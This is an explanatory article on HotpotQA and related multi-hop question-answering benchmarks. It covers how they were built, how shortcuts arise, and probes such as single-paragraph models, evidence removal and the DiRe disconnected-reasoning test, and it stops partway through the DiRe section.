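# Shortcuts in HotpotQA and other multi-hop question answering benchmarks: where they come from, how to test for them, and what the scores measure

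## How HotpotQA was built and what it was meant to measure

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system answers questions that depend on facts from two or more documents, one of which helps to find or use the other. For example, to answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a system can find the singer's name, Thom Yorke, in an article about the band, and his birthday in an article about Yorke. Each step to a further document counts as a hop. Yorke is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that connects two documents and that the question usually leaves unnamed. Someone who has never heard of him must identify him before they can tell which article gives the date.

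HotpotQA is the best-known benchmark for multi-hop question answering. Yang, Qi and colleagues introduced it in *HotpotQA* (2018) because they thought the existing question sets tested too little. Systems could answer most questions in *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of questions on single Wikipedia passages, by matching the question to one sentence. Other teams had generated multi-hop questions by rule from databases of facts, which limited the questions to the relations recorded in the database. Yang and colleagues wanted questions that people had written in ordinary English and that no single document could answer. The launch announcement on the HotpotQA website gives the example of asking which city Facebook launched in. Wikipedia's article on Facebook did not contain the answer at the time, but the article on Mark Zuckerberg places the launch at Harvard University, and the article on Harvard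 places the university in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### What makes a score valid

A benchmark measures the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. Researchers must infer from that percentage whether the system combines facts across documents, and the inference may be wrong. Psychologists and education researchers have the same problem with examinations and discuss it as a question of validity. Shepard (2016) cites the definition on which three American professional bodies agree: validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. By this definition, a HotpotQA score could be good evidence that a system reads encyclopaedia paragraphs accurately but poor evidence that it can chain two facts together.

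The psychologist Samuel Messick made the same point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity depends on what the scores mean, which in turn depends on who takes the test and in what conditions, as well as on the items. A score can mislead because the test is too narrow and misses part of the ability, or because it also measures things unrelated to the ability. One form of the second problem, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, matters most for multi-hop questions. Some test-takers score too high because stray clues in the wording or format let them answer correctly by an irrelevant route, or because they already know the material, as when a pupil has read the passage at home.

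The stray clues in a benchmark often come from the way its makers produced the questions. A construction artefact is a regularity that results from how the benchmark was made and is unrelated to the ability under test. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was supposed to need. Whether a shortcut is a defect depends on the claim someone wants to make, and Messick warned that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. A company that only wants correct answers to Wikipedia trivia can accept a system that uses shortcuts. But the score may mislead the company if it expects the system to connect two contracts or two medical records, because the clues that helped on Wikipedia may be missing there.

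Makers of AI benchmarks have been slow to adopt this way of thinking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity. It distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark targets, the task used to represent it, and the metric used to score the task. For HotpotQA, the phenomenon is multi-hop reasoning, the task is answering a question from a collection of paragraphs, and the metric is agreement with a reference answer. Labeling a benchmark "reasoning" does little to ensure that its task and metric capture that ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed no more closely between benchmarks for the same ability than between benchmarks for different abilities. Understanding what a HotpotQA score means therefore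 requires looking at how the questions were created.

### From Wikipedia links to questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and asked for questions that needed all of them. This did not work because the paragraphs in most sets had too little to do with one another. The team then used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related pairs. A link usually expresses a relation between two things, and it also identifies which thing the writer means when several share a name.

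The team downloaded the 1 October 2017 version of English Wikipedia and extracted the links from the first paragraph of every article. They chose first paragraphs because these tend to contain many facts worth asking about. The HotpotQA website later specified that, in the collection that systems search, "first paragraph" means the first one with more than 50 characters. The links form a directed graph, called the hyperlink graph, in which an edge (a, b) means that the first paragraph of article a links to article b. In the opening example, a would be Radiohead and b would be Thom Yorke. Article b usually serves as the bridge entity.

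Many links are hard to turn into good questions. Articles often link to countries, for instance, without having much in common with them, and crowd workers struggle to ask sensible questions about the IPv4 protocol. So the team restricted b to a hand-curated set of pages, B. They drew 591 categories from lists of popular pages that WikiProject, a group of Wikipedia editors, maintains. For each category they sampled pairs of linked articles, checked by hand whether a multi-hop question was possible, and kept the category if it usually was.

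Collection then ran as a loop. On each pass, with probability 0.75, the program picked a random page b from B, then a random page a that linked to b, and showed a worker the first paragraph of each. Choosing b first gave every page in B the same chance, however many articles linked to it. The worker wrote a question that required both paragraphs, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that determine it. Those sentences are called supporting facts, the two paragraphs are called gold paragraphs, and questions from this branch of the loop are called bridge questions. In one pair, the article on the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, lists Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the article on Hield lists his team as the Sacramento Kings. The worker asked which team the tournament's most valuable player plays for.

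The remaining quarter of the loop's iterations produced comparison questions, which are about two entities of the same kind. For these the team curated 42 lists from Wikipedia, such as a list of the highest mountains on Earth. The program picked a list, with longer lists more likely to be chosen, and then picked two entries from it at random. The two articles did not have to be linked. One typical question is whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

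Yang and colleagues planned for half of the comparison questions to have yes or no as their answer, to guard against shortcuts that let a reader answer from one paragraph. For example, a worker given paragraphs on the bands Iron Maiden, from the UK, and AC/DC, from Australia, might ask which of them is from the UK. The paragraph on Iron Maiden is enough to answer that question, but a reader needs both paragraphs to answer whether the bands come from the same country.

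The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One bonus went to those who wrote the most examples in each batch of 200, and another depended on examples written per hour. The bonuses were meant to produce better data at lower cost, but both rewarded volume, and neither depended on whether a question needed two paragraphs. The most prolific workers contributed more than 70% of the data. The team collected 112,779 valid examples.

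### What "hard" means

Yang and colleagues then sorted the examples twice, first to separate out single-hop questions, which can be answered from one paragraph. They read roughly three to ten questions from each of the prolific workers. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions in a part of the training data called *train-easy*. Because they sorted by worker rather than by question, a single-hop question from a generally careful worker stayed in the pool, as did everything from the less prolific workers, whom they did not sample.

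For the second sort, the team built a question-answering model based on the best designs of the day, a recurrent neural network that reads a text word by word. They used three-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on two thirds of the questions and answers the remaining third, rotating until every question has an answer from a model that never trained on it. Questions that the model answered correctly and with high confidence became *train-medium*. The development set, which researchers use to tune and compare systems, and the two test sets came only from the remaining questions.

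| Part | How the examples got there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | written by prolific workers whose sampled questions mostly needed one paragraph | 18,089 |
| train-medium | answered correctly and confidently by the 2018 model | 56,814 |
| train-hard | random share of the remainder | 15,661 |
| dev | random share of the remainder | 7,405 |
| test, distractor setting | random share of the remainder | 7,405 |
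| test, full-wiki setting | random share of the remainder | 7,405 |

The *train-medium* part is exactly 60% of the 94,690 questions left after the first sort, which suggests that the team set the confidence threshold to get a round figure. Whether HotpotQA labels a question "hard" therefore depends on one 2018 model and the threshold the team chose.

Because a model that relies on shortcuts finds questions with shortcuts easiest, the second sort may have removed some of them, but only those whose shortcuts this particular model found and was sure of. The sort hardly changed the share of multi-hop questions. Yang and colleagues checked by hand and judged 93.3% of *train-medium* and 92.0% of the development set to be multi-hop. The mix of question types did change. Questions that ask for an entity with several properties made up 32% of *train-medium* and 15% of the development set, so the 2018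 model was particularly good at that type.

Later researchers have tended to accept the labels as given. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) counts the medium and hard examples as multi-hop, and *KGCaRe* (2026), which tests a new system on 500 development questions, describes all questions in that set as "hard/complex multihop questions". The "hard/complex" part of that description is long out of date for current models. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues took 250 questions from each of three reading benchmarks, including HotpotQA, and removed or relabelled the faulty ones. OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024 made at most five errors on each cleaned set, and the sets held between 164 and 209 questions.

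### Two settings and four scores

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two gold paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs in random order. In the full-wiki setting, it receives only the question and has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. Each setting has its own test questions, so that the gold paragraphs supplied in the distractor setting cannot give away answers in the full-wiki setting. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) explains that the organisers keep both test sets private and score submissions through a public leaderboard. Most studies of HotpotQA's flaws therefore use the public development set.

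Yang and colleagues chose the eight distractors by using the question as a search query and taking paragraphs that ranked as similar to it. The search used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old and simple measure of word similarity. Each word in a text gets a weight that rises with how often the word occurs there and falls with how many texts in the whole collection contain it, so "Radiohead" gets a high weight and "the" gets almost none. Two texts are similar if they share heavily weighted words. The version here, which comes from the search component in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), also counts pairs of neighbouring words. The distractors need not resemble the second gold paragraph, whose subject a bridge question usually doesn't name, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they contain a second plausible answer.

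Two scores for the answer come from SQuAD. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to the reference after the scoring program has dropped capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "Fort Richardson, California" and the system answers "Fort Richardson". Every word of the answer is right, so precision is 1. The answer covers two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

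F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8

The program averages this over all questions, and scores are usually reported out of 100. In *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, a copy of the evaluation script, yes and no answers earn either full credit or none. The script compares each answer with a single reference, whereas SQuAD allowed several and took the best match, so a correct answer that is worded differently can lose points. Vendrow and colleagues found issues in up to 30% of the examples in the reading benchmarks they examined, mostly because open-ended questions had acceptable answers that the benchmarks did not list.

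HotpotQA adds two scores. The first uses EM and F1 to compare the sentences the system picks as supporting facts with those the worker marked. The second, the joint score, multiplies the precision on the answer by the precision on the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the products. If the system in the example above also picked two sentences, one of which was among the two marked, its joint precision would be 1 × 0.5 and its joint recall 2/3 × 0.5, for a joint F1 of 0.4. These scores were meant to make systems show their evidence. But the supporting-fact score only measures which sentences a system selected, and a system can select both marked sentences without having used the first to find the second.

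The 2018 model reached an answer F1 of 58.3 on the development set in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting, with joint F1 scores of 40.9 and 17.7. To measure human performance, the team had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 development and test questions, then compared the original workers' answers with the new ones. The answer F1 was 91.4, so the questions mostly have clear answers that people agree on. The comparison does not measure how many workers needed both paragraphs.

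When the model had to search for its own paragraphs, its F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues say this is because a comparison question usually contains both of the names that the search needs. For a bridge question, the search has to find an article whose title is not in the question, and the ten retrieved paragraphs often lacked one of the two gold paragraphs. The full-wiki score is therefore in good part a measure of search.

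### The team's own audit

Yang and colleagues also read 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged what kind of reasoning each required.

| What the question requires | Share of 100 |
|---|---|
| Identify the bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | 42% |
| Compare two entities | 27% |
| Find the entity that has several properties | 15% |
| Infer a property of an entity through a bridge entity | 6% |
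| Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts | 2% |
| One paragraph is enough | 6% |
| No answer possible | 2% |

Only the first row describes the Radiohead pattern. The third contains questions like "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", for which one paragraph lists former players and the other gives Dave Parker's nickname. A reader can start from either paragraph, and someone who starts with the one about Parker may not need the list. The data still labels such questions "bridge" because the labels "bridge" and "comparison" record how the team collected a question, as *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* also notes. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) counts 5,918 bridge questions (80%) and 1,487 comparison questions (20%) in the development set,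 compared with the planned 75% and 25%.

The team's main evidence that HotpotQA tests multi-hop reasoning is that only 6% of a sample of 100 questions were single-hop. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 13%. A larger weakness is that Yang and colleagues judged which facts a full justification of the answer would need, while a system only has to pick the right few words out of ten paragraphs, which is easier. A year later, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) took the distractors into account and estimated that 27% of bridge questions need multi-hop reasoning.

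### What the procedure fixes in advance

Some properties of HotpotQA questions were set before crowd workers wrote them, and these properties hold across the benchmark regardless of what the workers asked.

- The two gold paragraphs of a bridge question are exactly one link apart, and the link sits in the opening paragraph of one of them. The organisers also released a version of the paragraphs with the links intact, so a system can follow them. Most collections of documents outside Wikipedia have no such links.
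- The page at the far end of the link belongs to a set that the team chose for its popularity and suitability. The bridge entity therefore normally has an article of its own, with its name as the title. Workers did have some freedom here. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". It names the band, which has the article, and leaves out the singer Andrew Wood, who is the real connection.
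- Two paragraphs suffice for every question that has an answer at all. A system never has to work out how many documents it needs, and it can stop searching once it has a matching pair.
- A comparison question names both of its entities, with few exceptions. The system can look up each one separately, and nothing it learns from the first paragraph is necessary for finding the second.

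## Check whether one paragraph is enough

The most direct way to find out whether a benchmark needs multi-hop reasoning is to test a model that can't do any. A single-hop model reads each paragraph or sentence separately, so it can't use a fact from one to interpret another. If every question needed two paragraphs, such a model would do little better than guess, so if it scores well, many of the questions must have a shortcut. It makes sense to run this test first because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a question requires.

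### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Sewon Min, Eric Wallace and colleagues ran this test on HotpotQA for *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. They built their model, single-paragraph BERT, on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers could adapt to a new task with some further training. In the distractor setting, single-paragraph BERT processes the ten paragraphs as ten separate inputs, each consisting of the question and one paragraph. For each input it does two things:

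- It finds the stretch of text in the paragraph that is most likely to be the answer.
- It computes four numbers. Three of them, y_span, y_yes and y_no, score the possibilities that the answer is that stretch of text, "yes" or "no". The other, y_empty, scores the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer.

The ten results meet only at the end, when the program keeps the paragraph with the lowest y_empty and throws the rest away:

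j = the paragraph i with the smallest y_empty(i)

answer = whichever option has the largest score among y_span(j), y_yes(j) and y_no(j)

In training, the target for y_empty was 0 for a paragraph that contained the answer and 1 for all others, so the model learns to recognise paragraphs that look as if they answer the question. For the question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer, it can detect that the paragraph on Thom Yorke gives a musician's date of birth, but it cannot use the paragraph on Radiohead to check that Yorke is the band's singer.

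Single-paragraph BERT reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development set in the distractor setting. The other systems that Min and colleagues listed in March 2019, most of them designed to combine paragraphs, scored between 58 and 70. Some of the lead over the 2018 baseline, which scored 58.28, is due to BERT, a much stronger reader than the baseline's recurrent network. DFGN is a fairer comparison because it also uses BERT, with an added graph that connects entities across paragraphs. It scored 68.49 on the hidden test set, so its method for combining paragraphs added only about 1.4 points.

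In the full-wiki setting, single-paragraph BERT scored an F1 of 38.40, against 32.89 to 48.87 for the other systems. (One sentence of the paper gives 38.06, which is the score of another system, QFE.) Most of the difficulty in this setting was in the search, so the score is weak evidence that the questions need multi-hop reasoning. Min's team used the same kind of TF-IDF search that had supplied HotpotQA's distractors. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised the F1 only to 39.12, because the search still missed gold paragraphs. When the team added the two gold paragraphs to the 500, the F1 rose to 53.12, even though the model couldn't combine information from different paragraphs and had hundreds of wrong ones to choose from.

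### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from the paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on the bonobo.

The eight distractors describe a nature reserve in northern France, a French village known for fossils, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, and four islets and reserves in the Caribbean. All eight contain the French phrase "Réserve Naturelle", which is presumably why the search returned them. They resemble the question and the first gold paragraph, but not the second. The second gold paragraph is the only one of the ten about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called", so a reader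 can answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without learning which animal lives in the reserve.

This shortcut disappears when the model has to choose from all of Wikipedia, since plenty of animals have had other names. But then TF-IDF search has trouble finding the bonobo paragraph, because the question doesn't contain the word "bonobo" for it to match.

### How many bridge questions need both paragraphs

People can use the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions from the development set to graduate students in natural language processing. With all ten paragraphs, the students reached an F1 of 87.37. A different group answered the same questions without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer and reached 82.06, only about five points lower, although that paragraph was supposed to be necessary. Some students may have already known the missing fact, so the second score may slightly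 overstate how well the questions can be answered from the remaining paragraphs.

To find out why this was so easy, the team sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Finding | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? The distractors offer several universities. | 27% |
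| The distractors are too weak | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one. | 35% |
| The question contains redundant evidence | Which industrialist, the "father of modern American shipbuilding", founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had only one founder. | 26% |
| The question has only one step | When did the band Poison release a certain album? | 8% |
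| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | | 4% |

Better distractor paragraphs could make the questions with weak distractors multi-hop, but not those with redundant evidence. For example, the paragraph that names the founder of Kaiser Ventures is enough to answer the question about him, however many paragraphs a system has to search, because the description of him as a shipbuilder isn't needed. So at most 62% of these bridge questions could need two paragraphs, even in the full-wiki setting. Better distractors are also hard to find. When Min's team picked new ones to mislead their model, a retrained version recovered most of its score.

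The 27% is far below the 92% that Yang and colleagues found because Min's team judged whether one of the ten paragraphs was enough to answer the question, while Yang's team judged what a full justification of the answer needs.

The two audits roughly agree on how many questions have only one step. Yang's team found 6%, and Min's team found 8%. If questions with weak distractors or redundant evidence count as multi-hop, because their wording does describe two steps, Min's multi-hop share rises from 27% to 88%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about these questions, which describe two steps but can be answered with one. The figures are rough, because both samples had only 100 questions and Yang's included comparison questions. The true value behind the 27% could plausibly be from 19% to 36%. Min's way of counting is still the relevant one for interpreting a score in the distractor setting,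 because a system gets credit for the answer whether or not it has a justification.

### Matching types and matching words

The actress and bonobo questions each reveal the type of answer needed, and only one candidate of that type is available. To test how well a model could do with this clue alone, Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word. The question about Corliss Archer becomes "What government position was held", which doesn't mention the actress, the character or the film. Single-paragraph BERT still reached an F1 of 52.13, compared with 67.08 on the full questions and 58.28 for the 2018 baseline, which also had the full questions.

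A second kind of shortcut depends on wording. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, give the example of a question that asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader should first learn that the family runs the Oberoi Group and then look up where the group has its head office. But one sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and this sentence shares so many words with the question that a system can go straight to it.

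Chen and Durrett tested for this with models that read one sentence at a time, an even tighter restriction than reading one paragraph. Their simpler model turns the question and each sentence into lists of numbers, h_q and h_s, and gives the sentence the score

S = h_sᵀ W h_q

where W is a table of weights that the model learns in training. It picks the sentence with the highest score and gets credit if the answer appears there. A stronger version, which they call Factored BiDAF, first compares the individual words of the sentence with those of the question. The table shows how often each method picked a sentence with the answer on three benchmarks, one of which, WikiHop, is an earlier multi-hop benchmark that a program assembled from a database.

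| Method | SQuAD | HotpotQA | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sentence at random | 22.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Simpler model | 70.0% | 45.4% | 60.9% |
| Factored BiDAF | 88.0% | 57.2% | 66.1% |

Finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than giving the answer, particularly when the sentence contains several plausible answers. These figures are therefore not comparable with F1 scores and, as Chen and Durrett acknowledge, may overstate how well the sentence-by-sentence models do. SQuAD is a useful comparison because most of its questions need only one sentence. Factored BiDAF scored 31 points lower on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, so reading sentences separately misses something in HotpotQA. But the model still found the answer sentence for more than half of the HotpotQA questions.

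Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, turned word overlap into a rule that a program can apply without training a model. The program takes the five words on each side of the answer and drops the stop words (common words like "the" and "in"). S is the set of remaining words, and O is the set of words in S that also appear in the question. A question has the shortcut if O contains at least two words and |O|/|S| is at least 0.65. In the Oberoi sentence, the five words before "Delhi" are "with its head office in". Dropping the stop words leaves "head" and "office", which are both in the question.

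By this rule, 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a subset of HotpotQA had the shortcut. In *2WikiMultihopQA*, a 2020 benchmark that fills templates with facts from a database, 56 of 5,791 did (1%). This is probably because HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote their questions with the paragraphs in front of them and borrowed the wording, which a template can't do.

The count is rough, because Ho's team set the thresholds by looking at 40 examples and the rule does not check whether a wrong sentence matches the question just as well. A benchmark with a low count can still have other shortcuts. Many answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are in the first sentence of a paragraph, and a model can learn to look there. When Ho's team added one unrelated sentence to each paragraph, the exact match score of a model trained only to give answers fell by 13.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 3.0% on the HotpotQA subset.

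### Comparison questions

Single-paragraph BERT did much worse on comparison questions. Min and colleagues used rules to sort these questions by the operation each one requires.

- Questions that compare numbers or dates always need both paragraphs, for example which of the writers Arthur Conan Doyle and Penelope Lively was born first. They made up 45% of comparison questions, and the model scored 54.46 F1 on them.
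- Questions that combine yes or no facts sometimes need both paragraphs. If someone asks whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines, and the first turns out not to be, the answer is already "no". These made up 36%, and the model scored 56.16.
- Questions that ask which of two things has a property need only one paragraph. If Henry Roth was not from England, then the English writer must be Robert Erskine Childers. These made up 17%, and the model scored 70.54.

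The rules could not place the remaining 2%. Most comparison questions offer two options, so random guessing gets about half of them right, and a score of 54 or 56 is close to chance. The 2018 baseline's F1 of 55.1 on comparison questions therefore also looks weak, although it is not far below its 59.1 on bridge questions. A model that cannot compare two paragraphs scores about as well on the questions that require comparing them.

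Questions about which of two things has a property are the type Yang's team warned about with their Iron Maiden and AC/DC example.

### WikiHop and the clues in answer options

WikiHop, an earlier benchmark than HotpotQA, also had this problem, and Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel looked for it. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) describes how they built WikiHop with a program instead of human question writers. (Chen and Durrett mistakenly describe human annotators following the links.) The program started from facts in Wikidata, a database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Leaving out the object turns the fact into a question.

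The program dropped every question whose answer appeared in the subject's own article. For each remaining question, it started from the subject's article and followed mentions of other entities to their articles, through chains of up to three documents. The article on the Hanging Gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The one on Mumbai mentions India, and the one on the Arabian Sea mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. Every country the program reached became an answer option, and every document on the way became part of the reading. The program discarded the question if it didn't reach the right answer. The benchmark has 51,318 questions, with about 20 options and 14 documents each on average.

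This procedure repeatedly paired some documents with the same answer, an artefact that Welbl's team caught before release. If the article on London was among the documents, for example, the answer was probably "United Kingdom", whatever the question. A program that used only such pairings got 74.6% of the questions right. The team removed every example containing a document and an option that had appeared together more than 20 times with that option as the correct answer. This cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738 and the program's accuracy to 36.7%.

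They also checked how many questions needed more than one document. They read 100 examples and found that one document was enough for 9%. For 44.1% of the questions whose answers crowd workers accepted as at least likely, a majority of workers thought one document was enough. For example, one question was about the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The program had linked him to Poland through his birthplace, but his own article calls him a Polish footballer.

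WikiHop's answer options were a further weakness. Chen and Durrett trained a model that saw only the question and the options. It answered 59.7% of the development questions correctly, while three published systems that read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. In one question about the employer of a man named Navarro, the National Autonomous University of Mexico was the only option that could employ anyone.

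HotpotQA normally has no answer options, so models can't use them to guess the answer. Chen and Durrett made a multiple-choice version in which each question had the right answer and nine entities picked at random from the paragraphs. A model without the documents scored 68.0%, while two models that read them scored 68.8% and 70.0%. Random options are easy to rule out, so more carefully chosen ones would probably make this shortcut less effective. Anyone who converts a multi-hop benchmark to multiple choice for easier scoring should first test the model without documents.

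To remove clues in WikiHop's answer options, Welbl's team released a masked version that replaces each option, wherever it occurs, with a placeholder such as MASK7, and changes the placeholders from question to question. Accuracy fell from 38.8% to 12.0% for a program that always chose the most common answer for the type of question, but rose from 42.9% to 54.5% for BiDAF, a neural model that reads the documents. Masking doesn't prevent a single document from giving the answer away.

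### What a single-hop model cannot show

When a single-hop model answers a question correctly, this suggests that the question can be solved from one paragraph, but not that other models solved it that way. DFGN and single-paragraph BERT have nearly the same score, but DFGN may have connected the paragraphs on questions where BERT only matched the answer type. The test can also misjudge the question itself. If two or three paragraphs contain a candidate answer of the right type, a model that picks one at random will sometimes be right on a question that needs two paragraphs. A weak single-hop model may also fail on a question that a stronger one could answer.

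Two models trained on the same WikiHop questions seem to have relied on different documents to answer them. Welbl and colleagues deleted every document that mentioned none of the answer options, which removed many of the linking documents. On the masked test set, BiDAF fell from 54.5% to 44.6%, so it had apparently used the linking documents. FastQA, another neural model, rose from 35.8% to 38.0%, so it apparently had not. But on the questions that crowd workers had confirmed as multi-document, BiDAF lost only two points.

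Similar answer scores can hide large differences in how well systems choose paragraphs. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a system that selects two of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs and then writes an answer. One version scores the paragraphs as a pair, and the other scores each paragraph on its own. On bridge questions, the answer F1 was 75.7 for pair scoring and 71.6 for separate scoring. The gap was much larger for choosing the right paragraphs, where pair scoring had an F1 of 87.3 and separate scoring had 68.6.

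One question was about Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria who lived in a town where two rivers meet. The separate version picked the paragraph on York, which names the rivers, but its second choice was a paragraph about a publisher called Two Rivers Press instead of the one on Copsi. Measuring how much of a particular model's score comes from this kind of unconnected reading requires running a probe on that model.

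### Removing evidence from current models

To test large language models, researchers usually remove evidence from the text instead of training a restricted model. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deleted the supporting sentences from one gold paragraph at a time in 300 HotpotQA questions and tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Average accuracy was 81.2% with the full text and 69.7% with one piece of evidence missing. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text left it at 81.5%, so the loss came from the missing evidence. Results were almost identical across the three models.

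Tao and colleagues summarise this with a measure they call the Behavioral Necessity Rate. For each question that a model gets right with the full text, they calculate the share of supporting pieces whose removal makes the model fail, then average the shares. If a question has two pieces, and removing one makes the model fail but removing the other doesn't, that question counts as 0.5. A model that needed every piece would score 100%. The average was 16.6% on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 27.4% on *MuSiQue*, a 2022 benchmark that chains single-hop questions together.

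These rates are too low for shortcuts in the text to be the whole explanation. According to *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), exactly one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer in 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions. For these questions, one of the two deletions removes the supporting sentences from the paragraph with the answer. If the models could take answers only from supporting sentences, that deletion alone would make the rate 50% for these questions and about 36% overall. The measured rate is less than half of that, although on a different sample. Tao's team left the paragraph's other sentences in place, so the answer may sometimes have remained there or in a distractor. But models trained on Wikipedia can also remember the answer, and the measure does not distinguish memory from a shortcut.

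Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, separated the two on MuSiQue. They first asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, for the fact in the first document without showing it any text. Then they removed that document, left the one with the answer in place, and asked the full question. The results for two-hop questions were as follows.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Knew the first fact | Accuracy with all documents | Accuracy without the first document |
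|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step, no extra training | no | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning step by step, no extra training | yes | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| After training on MuSiQue | no | 63.9% | 36.2% |
| After training on MuSiQue | yes | 57.5% | 52.2% |

Removing the first document reduced accuracy much less when the model already had the first fact in memory. When it did not, the version with no extra training still kept about a third of its accuracy, and the version trained on MuSiQue kept more than half. Neither version could identify the entity the question was about, so they must have used other clues, such as the type of the answer or the wording of the last document. Training on a benchmark's own questions seems to teach a model which of these clues work. On four-hop questions, removing the first document did not reduce the trained model's accuracy.

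Another way to rule out memory is to use events that never happened. *NeoQA* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about invented news, and one option is that the text doesn't contain the answer. When the researchers withheld only the evidence that identified the bridge entity, that option was correct. When the models erred, they mostly picked the answer that would have been correct with the missing evidence. When no text contained the answer, their errors were mostly a different wrong option. So the text containing the answer was enough to draw the models to it, even though nothing connected that text to the question. The answer options may have made this easier than in HotpotQA, where a model has to find the answer in the paragraphs itself.

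## Measure how much of a score comes from unconnected reading

A single-hop model can show that many HotpotQA questions have shortcuts, but not how often another model uses them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a probe that estimates this for any model. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, which means finding each supporting fact separately, without using one to find another, and then merging the results. The probe prevents the model from seeing all the supporting facts together and measures how much of its score remains.

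### The Cold War question

One question in the paper asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact in the text is that the Cold War started in 1947, and another is that India gained independence in 1947. A reader can use the year in the first fact to find the second, or start from India and check the year.

But suppose India is the only country in the text with a date of independence. A model can then pick India because the question asks for a newly independent country. It can also pick the fact about the Cold War, because no other fact mentions it. Its answer and both supporting facts are right, although it never compared the two dates.

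A model may find one fact in isolation, since every search has to start somewhere, but that fact must then help it select or use another. Trivedi and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement because people can disagree about what counts as combining facts in a meaningful way.

### The condition and the number of splits

Let C be everything the model reads and F the supporting facts within it. Split F into two nonempty parts, F1 and F2, that share no facts. Then run the model twice on the same question, once on C without F2 and once on C without F1, so that neither run includes all the supporting facts.

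Next, merge the two outputs by a rule too simple to do any reasoning. If the runs give the answers a1 and a2 with confidence scores s(a1) and s(a2), and pick out the sets of supporting facts G1 and G2, the rules are:

merged answer = whichever of a1 and a2 has the higher confidence score

merged supporting facts = G1 ∪ G2 (everything that either run picked out)

If the merged output is right, the model meets the DiRe condition on that question. In the Cold War example, the run without the Cold War fact still returns India, and the run without the India fact still finds the Cold War fact, so the merged output gets full marks.

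For HotpotQA, Trivedi et al. used the two gold paragraphs as the supporting facts because they found the sentence-level labels too noisy. Two facts can be split in only one way, so each question needs two extra runs, both on nine paragraphs.

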